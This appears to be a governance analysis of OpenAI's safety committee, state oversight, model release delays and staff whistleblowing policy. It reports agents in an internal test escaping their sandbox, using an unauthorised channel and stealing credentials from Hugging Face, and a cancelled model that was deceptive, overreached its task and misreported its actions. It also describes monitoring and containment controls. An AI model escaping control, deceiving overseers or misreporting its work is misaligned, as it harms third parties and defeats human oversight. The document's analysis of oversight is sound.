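Bonta promised in October 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". For most of the next year, until after the Hugging Face attack, any oversight they carried out was private. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI by early October 2026 (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and Delaware had served one by 2 November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face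 hack*).

On 16 November Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

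OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. No court has ruled on the allegation. If Bonta is right, the meetings and information OpenAI promised in 2025 did not give the state what it needed to understand the most serious safety failure since the restructuring.

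The lawsuit is the strongest action either office has taken, but it doesn't seem to rely much on the 2025 terms. The complaint's cover cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses with no charitable mission, so Bonta could probably have brought a similar case if the committee had never existed. Suing the Foundation as well as the company fits the idea that the nonprofit is responsible for safety, though the complaint groups the two together as "OpenAI".

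As of early December, Delaware is not publicly known to have sued, and neither office is known to have asked a court to enforce the committee's powers.

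## Has the committee delayed or stopped anything?

### What Zico Kolter has said

In November 2025, a few days after OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, the Associated Press published an interview with Zico Kolter, the committee's chair (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Kolter said the committee has "the ability to do things like request delays of model releases" until the company has taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential.

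Kolter said more about what the committee looks at. His list included agents that leak data after reading malicious text online, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), models that help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. This list is much broader than the Preparedness Framework, which covers only the most severe harm. By Kolter's account, a model could concern the committee even if it were far below the framework's High threshold.

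Six months later, testifying under oath in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, rated OpenAI compliant with the term on halting releases because of this testimony. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, was among those who signed the audit. He had told the Associated Press in November that nobody yet knew whether the states' terms would matter a great deal or be "just the words on paper". So some of OpenAI's most persistent critics now accept that the committee has used its power.

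Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence. He had an obvious interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath, and the opposing side in the case had reason to expose any exaggeration.

OpenAI's published rules don't require the committee to review a model before its release. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that it reviews at least some models anyway, and that the launch waits until the members have the data they asked for. That is closer to an approval than anything in the Preparedness Framework. But he said the committee "requested" delays, not that it ordered them. If executives have never pushed back, the committee's power to insist on a delay is untested.

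In the passage that the coalition quotes, Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. He testified on 12 May 2026, so neither formal request can be one of the slowdowns that OpenAI announced that summer and autumn.

### The record, release by release

The table covers the releases where a delay or an objection would have mattered most. "Silent" means OpenAI's main posts about the decision do not mention the committee. "Unclear" means only that the committee's part, if any, is not established.

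| Model | Did the date move? | Who announced the decision, and the reason given | What OpenAI says the committee did |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (September 2024) | No known change | OpenAI announced the review and gave no reason to wait | Reviewed the launch criteria and the safety results |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | OpenAI withdrew it days after release | Altman and OpenAI: the model flattered users too much | Unclear |
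| Open-weight model (August 2025) | Yes, twice | Altman: first more research, then more safety tests | Unclear |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No known change | No delay announced | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | No known change | No delay announced | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes, by an unstated amount | OpenAI: possible Critical cybersecurity capability | Silent |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | OpenAI cancelled the release | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems: poor results on alignment tests | Unclear |
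| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | No known change | No delay announced | Unclear |

The clearest public account of the committee examining a particular model concerns o1. On 16 September 2024, four days after releasing o1-preview, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. The committee was only then becoming independent, so the members who did this review probably still included Altman and the heads of the company's technical teams. OpenAI didn't say whether the members approved the launch, objected to anything or asked for changes.

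The GPT-4o update of April 2025 differs because the problem reached the public before OpenAI acted. The update made ChatGPT agree with users and praise them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company later acknowledged that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch, but it had gone ahead because its other results, including trials with users, looked good.

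A safety committee could settle this kind of disagreement, and by Kolter's description it was within the committee's scope, since a chatbot that encourages whatever a distressed person believes can do real harm. But OpenAI had promised to brief the committee on "major model releases", and a change to an existing model's personality may not have counted as one. If so, the members could have had full authority to stop the update but not known about it.

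The best-known postponement before Kolter's testimony was the delay of OpenAI's open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use afterwards. In June 2025 Altman postponed the release, saying the researchers had come up with something unexpected that needed more time. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

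The second postponement fits Kolter's description of a delay until certain safety measures are in place, and the date fits too, so it may well have resulted from one of the two formal requests. But this is a guess, because Altman presented the decision as the company's own, and a careful company would have had good reasons to wait even without a committee.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, less than a week after Altman postponed the open-weight model for the second time. The agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risks. In June, as its models approached that level, OpenAI had outlined the safeguards, expert help and extra testing it was preparing. It had therefore done some of the safety work before the launch, and the committee may have had little reason to delay the release. The agent was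 also safer to release than a model people could download, because OpenAI could still change it or switch it off.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has long criticised OpenAI, complained that the company had launched the model without safeguards the framework required to address the risk of the model itself acting against its developers' wishes, as opposed to criminals misusing it. The group argued that this broke California's AI safety law, which requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

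OpenAI disputed the claim. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. In OpenAI's view, this model could not do that.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the dispute is awkward for the committee either way. The committee was supposed to approve the launch criteria. If the criteria were ambiguous on a question this important, someone had to decide what they meant before the launch, and a committee with no employees on it would have been a much better choice than the executives who wanted to release the model. It is unclear whether anyone asked the committee. The complaint doesn't show that the committee failed to act, since its members could have considered the question and agreed with the company.

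### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published far more about the delay to GPT-6 Astra than about any earlier one. On 7 August 2026, it warned that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release to add safety measures. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, when Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed reporters.

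Astra was on sale two days later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, noted that this was about a month after the pause. The release could have been delayed by more or less than a month, because OpenAI hadn't published a planned launch date to compare with the actual one.

The delay did change what OpenAI released. OpenAI reported these results and restrictions:

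- Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, was 59%.
- OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with bait that invited a model to attack surrounding systems and not do its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, took the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
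- Monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.
- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

The committee is entitled to demand measures like these. They have a downside for OpenAI, since customers don't like a product that stops halfway through a job. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. It wrote that "we have delayed parts of Astra's development and release", without specifying who made the decision.

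凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a repost of a Chinese technology news report, described the committee as having the final say over new models, including Astra. This seems to conflict with the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The article may be loosely describing the committee's power to halt a release, and a secondhand report is weak evidence that the committee has any greater power. The article also said that Kolter had not yet commented publicly on the recent security incidents and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position.

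Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The coalition called this a rumour. If it is true, OpenAI accepted a commercial gain in return for weakening a safeguard it relies on, weeks after a serious monitoring failure. If such a trade-off came before the company's directors, they would have to judge it by the mission alone. The question was especially suited to the committee, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee considered it.

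### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI went further and cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. It also failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026).

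Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Developers want a model that stays within its instructions, but they also want to avoid "laziness", where it gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been too persistent. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

It isn't clear whose standard this was. Deception isn't one of the three capabilities OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework, but it could still matter there, because a model as good at hacking as Astra needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and those are harder to provide for a model that hides what it does. OpenAI may instead have applied its own standard that goes beyond the framework. The states' agreement lets the committee halt a release in that situation too. So the cancellation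 could have come from Jain's team, Altman or the committee, and any of them would have been acting within their role.

Cancelling a model about to go on sale is expensive, and OpenAI did it just before its annual developer conference. Jackson gave the company "a fair bit of credit" but called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thought a private company should not be the one making such decisions. His objection would still partly stand if the committee had made the decision, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and answers to no public body.

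OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waiting for a successor to GPT-6 Astra got one about a month later than planned. The obvious question for the committee before this launch was whether the deception that had sunk GPT-6.1 was gone. It is unclear whether the committee asked it.

### Does the power reach unreleased models?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

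OpenAI had chances to stop the test. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, the agents started communicating through an unauthorised channel on 12 May, the day Kolter testified. A team at OpenAI noticed this kind of communication as early as May but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

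Employees seem to have made each of these decisions. Whether the committee heard about any of them is unknown. Its known involvement came afterwards, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. The coalition welcomed the committee's role but doubted that part-time directors with no known staff could oversee the investigation thoroughly.

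OpenAI responded much more forcefully to the attack than to the warnings. According to the company, it immediately paused work in its research systems where frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that this run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

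OpenAI described these decisions in the first person plural, writing that "we" paused training and "we" restarted it. The restart is more relevant to the committee's role because it was less urgent. In an emergency, staff have to act at once and can tell the directors later, but a restart can wait, so there was time to ask the committee. It could have objected in the two days between the technical report and the restart. OpenAI has not said whether it asked the committee.

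The company now has stricter conditions for training and testing its most capable models:

- Isolation. Software that runs code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). Breaking out of one part of the system should not be enough to reach the internet.
- Monitoring. All reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools must have it, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra the rule covers every internal use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.
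- Alignment. OpenAI wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It did not publish a score or a test that a model has to pass.
- Stopping. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. That is a big improvement on June, when responders could link suspicious activity to a test and let it continue. The rule sensibly leaves out the committee, because five directors with other jobs can't respond in half an hour. But none of these rules gives the committee a role in slower decisions either, such as whether the evidence of alignment is good enough to start a large run.

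The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI wrote that the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The committee's oversight has therefore extended to some models before release since Astra's rating. Christiano, who joined the committee that month, described its job as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI", which is also broader than reviewing launches.

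This requirement for safeguards during development would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because the first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, which OpenAI said was not involved. The Frontier Governance Framework might have helped a little more. It mainly covers models in public use, but also some internal models where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Agents escaping a test environment seem to fit that description fairly well. Neither document gives the committee an explicit right to stop an internal test.

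OpenAI also said in September that its later tests suggested the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If this is right, the company was treating models more carefully when it sold them than when it tested them. The committee's clearest power is over releases, where the safeguards were already stronger. It would have had more to add inside the company, where its authority is less certain and it may not have known what was happening.

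### Why the public record is so thin

OpenAI has announced that the committee reviewed o1 in 2024 and oversaw an investigation in 2026.

Many launches plausibly needed no halt, and from August 2026 the company's leaders were slowing down by themselves, which left the committee less to stop. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kolter's committee twice thought a delay was needed. OpenAI itself also reversed the GPT-4o update within days, and the test that led to the Hugging Face attack should have ended in June.

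Perhaps the committee works by asking for changes before a release. Kolter's testimony supports this, since he said that requests for data had delayed models on many occasions. OpenAI usually doesn't announce launch dates far in advance, so if the members asked for another round of tests and it delayed a model by ten days, nobody outside the company would know. A good safety committee would probably spend most of its time this way, but the same description would fit a committee that asks a few polite questions, waits for the answers and always agrees.

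Confidentiality explains some of the gaps in the record, because Kolter gave it as his reason for not answering the Associated Press. It may also let staff speak more frankly, and a public account of why a model was unsafe could help attackers. But OpenAI has publicly explained why it held back Astra, given details of its new security controls and admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive. It could have mentioned the committee's part in those decisions without revealing anything more dangerous. Kolter gave the number of formal requests in his testimony, and there is no sign that this did any harm.

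OpenAI's interests don't make its silence much easier to interpret. Disclosing a delay forced by the committee would have helped answer critics who think the committee is decorative, but it would also have suggested that executives had wanted to release an unsafe model. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council in September 2026 that "we have unilaterally slowed down in the past". "Unilaterally" here most likely means without waiting for competitors, so the committee may have pressed for a slowdown even though the remark sounds like it describes a decision by the company's leaders.

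The last possibility is that the committee has never used its power against the wishes of OpenAI leadership. Unless Kolter's sworn testimony is false, it has used the power at least twice. "No pushback" could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, but it could equally mean that the two delays were short and did little harm to the company, or that the executives already had doubts. OpenAI's own leaders announced and defended the big slowdowns of 2026.

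The second explanation fits the evidence best, and confidentiality hides the details. The committee probably affects when models are released, but there is no public example of it having a serious disagreement with management, let alone winning one.

### What evidence would settle it

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its authority, how the company told it about safety incidents, and what it did in response. It also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how far its remit extends beyond launches. Some kinds of evidence would be more useful than others in telling the explanations apart:

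- A dated list of the committee's requests, with the planned and actual release dates. Delays of several weeks that ended with new safeguards would show that the committee changes what OpenAI releases. Delays of a day or two with no change to the model would suggest a formality.
- The recommendation that executives made before each request. If they wanted to launch and the committee stopped them, the narrower version of the last explanation would be wrong. One well-documented case would be enough.
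- The briefings the committee received in May, June and July 2026. If the members knew about the escaping agents and let the tests continue, the failure was partly theirs. If nobody told them, the problem was information, and a stronger power to halt releases would not have helped.
- The committee's part in the restart of 28 August. A vote before the restart would show that its power reaches training in practice, whatever the documents say. A briefing afterwards would suggest that it doesn't.
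- Old decisions, published after a year or so with the security details removed. If OpenAI refused even this, confidentiality would look less like a way to protect secrets and more like a way to avoid scrutiny.

A count of halted releases would not capture all of the committee's influence, because even an unused veto can influence executives. The number of times the committee asked for changes and got them would be more informative, especially alongside the number of times it asked and didn't get them.

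OpenAI could provide most of this in its annual report on its mission. The embedded assessors may reveal a little about how the committee handles disputes over access. Bonta's lawsuit may reveal more than either, because it concerns the same weeks in which OpenAI decided to keep testing, and a court can order a company to hand over records it would rather keep private.

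## Can staff take a safety concern to the board?

OpenAI's published policy gives staff no direct route to the board for safety concerns. Reports go to the company's Compliance team, which decides whether to tell the Safety and Security Committee. Staff can report anonymously through the integrity hotline, which OpenAI calls the Integrity Line.

### When did the hotline begin?

The hotline is older than the departures of May 2024, though people often count it among OpenAI's responses to them. OpenAI announced plans for a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, as one of several governance changes that followed the WilmerHale review. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024. The company gave that date almost two years later, but the March announcement shows that at least the plan came before Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May.

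OpenAI created its integrity hotline in response to the crisis over Altman's dismissal, but later cited it to answer a different complaint. When current and former employees published an open letter about whistleblowing on 4 June 2024, the company pointed to the hotline and to its week-old Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentioned the hotline straight after quoting OpenAI's reply to the letter, without saying when the company had created it. A reader could easily mistake the hotline for a new measure like the committee.

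### The open letter of June 2024

Thirteen people signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", a category that includes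 OpenAI's nonprofit board and its new committee, could counteract the companies' financial incentives.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that bar people from criticising the company over risks, and no withholding of equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. A "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
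3. A culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once the anonymous process existed, staff should try it first, but they wanted to keep the freedom to go public until then.

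One of them, Saunders, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get a concern addressed without having to trust the company to handle it alone. He also distinguished trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything that isn't public, including internal discussions. An email showing that a team skipped a safety test would be confidential but of little use to a competitor, so an employee could publish it under the fourth principle without revealing how the model works.

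OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. But the company ran the hotline, and the committee still had six company employees among its members, so neither gave staff the independent recipient that the signatories wanted.

### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, alleging that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements broke federal law, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said the agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and required them to give up their right to whistleblower compensation, which the government can pay for useful tips. This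 was a more serious charge than the one about non-disparagement agreements, because a company can often ask a former employee not to criticise it in public but has much less right to interfere when an employee reports to a regulator.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on 22 July in a letter published by Schatz's office. Whistleblower Network News linked the letter to the complaint and to the Post's report on the rushed testing of GPT-4o. The senators asked whether OpenAI had procedures for employees to raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and what happened to those concerns afterwards. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether it followed these practices itself.

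According to CapEdge, Altman's public answer that summer was mostly about exit terms OpenAI had already dropped. He didn't explain what would happen to a safety report inside the company. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, sent him another letter about whistleblower protections.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, becoming the first leading AI company to publish one. This let outsiders see for the first time where a report went.

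### The 2024 policy

Under the first published version of the policy, a safety concern was unlikely to reach the board unless it involved alleged misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or company policy. OpenAI (2024) said it would investigate alleged misconduct and pass certain categories of report to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including "research and product roadmap or launches", went to the teams responsible for the subject.

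If a tester thought a launch was unsafe but couldn't name a rule it broke, the concern would therefore have gone back to the people planning the launch. The policy did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which a month earlier had gained the power to delay releases.

### The 2026 policy

OpenAI replaced this three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. The new version applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which OpenAI (2026) defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff no longer have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The policy's examples include gaps in launch processes, weak safeguards and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework.

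This meets one of the main complaints in the open letter, which was that whistleblower protection usually depends on illegality. But OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff should start | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security team or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
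| Who handles it | Investigators, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Who on the board may hear of it | The Audit Committee | The Safety and Security Committee |
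| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, as a rule | No deadline, but Compliance says when its review is over |

Compliance and its experts decide whether a safety concern should go to the Safety and Security Committee. They can also send it to senior leadership or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or decide not to escalate it. The policy has no criteria for choosing between these options. An employee could write to a committee member directly, but OpenAI does not list this among its channels.

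Compliance also checks only who made a decision and what they knew, not whether the decision was safe. In the earlier invented example, half of SAG doubts a model's safeguards two weeks before launch. If one of the doubters used the Integrity Line, Compliance would find that SAG had discussed the problem and that the chief executive knew about it. Because the right people would be deciding with enough information, Compliance could follow the policy and still close the report without telling the committee. If its review took longer than two weeks, the model would already have launched.

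There are sensible reasons for handling safety concerns this way. Compliance staff are not AI researchers and can't be expected to settle technical disputes. Careful people often disagree about safety, and a committee of five part-time members would struggle to handle every disagreement at a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI also warns staff honestly that not every concern will be resolved to their satisfaction. But under the policy, the people who filter the committee's information work for the company it oversees. The committee could have received a short list of all safety reports without having to rule on each one.

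The line between misconduct and safety concerns is also a problem. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies is misconduct and gets a formal investigation, but an accidental breach, or a disagreement about what a policy requires, would more naturally count as a safety concern. In the dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own launch rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an employee who thought the company had misread its framework would probably not have got a formal investigation.

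### Anonymity and protection

Staff can use the Integrity Line by voice or in writing. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance can send the reporter questions through the line and receive answers without learning their identity, which is useful because anonymous reports often leave out something investigators need.

Technical anonymity can't always hide who made a report. If only six people know that a test went badly, a report about it must have come from one of them. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 version doesn't repeat this rule, but it commits OpenAI to respecting requests for anonymity and limits information to people who need it.

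OpenAI also prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Its definition of retaliation covers dismissal and demotion, as well as subtler forms such as isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers need to be able to do both, but a hostile manager would describe retaliation in the same terms.

It is unclear how far staff could enforce this promise. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, explains that internal policies generally don't create legal rights unless they explicitly say so. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. A dismissed employee would therefore depend mainly on whistleblower laws.

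Those laws can give more protection to people who report outside the company. The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but the Supreme Court has ruled that this covers only those who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reported only to the Integrity Line would not have that protection.

OpenAI now tells staff that they are always free to go to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress without informing the company first. Its policy links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page. This assurance addresses the most serious allegation in the SEC complaint, though the policy does not mention whistleblower compensation.

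### Did OpenAI meet the four demands?

| Demand in the open letter | OpenAI's position by 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging contracts or threats to earned equity | It dropped most non-disparagement terms and its power to cancel vested equity | Mostly |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Anonymous reports go to Compliance, which may tell the board. Staff can contact regulators themselves. No independent organisation receives reports | Partly |
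| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | It encourages debate inside the company and permits reports to authorities, but gives staff no general right to go public | Partly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | It treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct | No |

The largest gap in the second row concerns former employees. The signatories wanted them to have the same access as current staff, partly because people often speak more freely after they leave. OpenAI's general policy covers people who work for it now. Only its EU appendix extends protection to former employees, as EU law requires.

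The EU appendix also comes closest to the fourth demand. It acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes to the media if an earlier report got no proper response in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authorities could not be trusted with the evidence. A researcher in Dublin may therefore have legal protection for going to the media as a last resort that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

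The fourth demand was always the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge that the other processes had failed, and could be wrong or could publish something that helped hackers. OpenAI has argued that revealing its trade secrets could affect national security, which is plausible for model weights but much less so for an email about a skipped test. Its policy makes no exception for information like that email, which is the kind Saunders was trying to separate out.

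### What California's SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has given some staff at large AI developers rights that don't depend on company policy. OpenAI issued its revised policy the same month, so the law probably shaped it, though the company told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before it received the group's advice.

According to AIWI, the policy meets the law's core requirements, which are an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and the right to report to outside authorities. It does not explicitly commit OpenAI to four others:

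- monthly updates to the reporter while an investigation continues
- quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors
- an annual notice that tells employees about their rights
- a separate process for reports about senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of these things without having written them into the policy, so their absence from it doesn't mean the company is breaking the law. The law applies either way, but an employee who reads only the policy would not learn that the law requires monthly updates.

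The quarterly reports matter most here because they should inform directors of staff's safety concerns even if Compliance would not have escalated them. It is unclear which directors receive the reports, because the law applies to OpenAI OpCo LLC, whereas the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI could easily send the committee the same reports, but its policy doesn't require it to.

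The law gives access to the anonymous channel only to "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. OpenAI's policy does not limit the channel to them, which AIWI called a commendable approach that other companies should follow. An engineer who notices that a test environment can reach the internet may not count as a covered employee, but should still be able to report it under OpenAI's policy.

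### Outside assessments and figures on use

AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the 2024 policy. In its preliminary assessment of the new policy, it found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published.

In their survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its whistleblowing policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing first, because outsiders need to read its policy to find the weaknesses.

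AIWI's assessment is a little too generous about timing. It praised OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but these deadlines are in OpenAI's instructions for reporting misconduct, not its instructions for raising safety concerns.

Its other criticisms are sound. It says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives, and it finds no way for staff who disagree with the outcome of a report to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. In support, it cites a finding from research on federal whistleblower laws that more than nine in ten cases of retaliation by companies involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. If most whistleblowers report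 internally first, they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if external reporting were just as risky.

OpenAI has not published figures on how many people use the Integrity Line, how many reports concern AI safety, or how many reach the committee. The total alone would be hard to interpret, since few reports could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the hotline. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees at AI companies don't know, understand or trust their whistleblowing policies. The share of safety reports that Compliance passes to the committee would be much more informative, and OpenAI could publish it without identifying anyone.

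### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best-known safety warning at OpenAI since 2024 seems to have gone directly to executives rather than through the hotline. Months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

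OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. But the employees had first raised their concerns through normal business channels, as OpenAI's policy recommends, and had reached people with the power to act.

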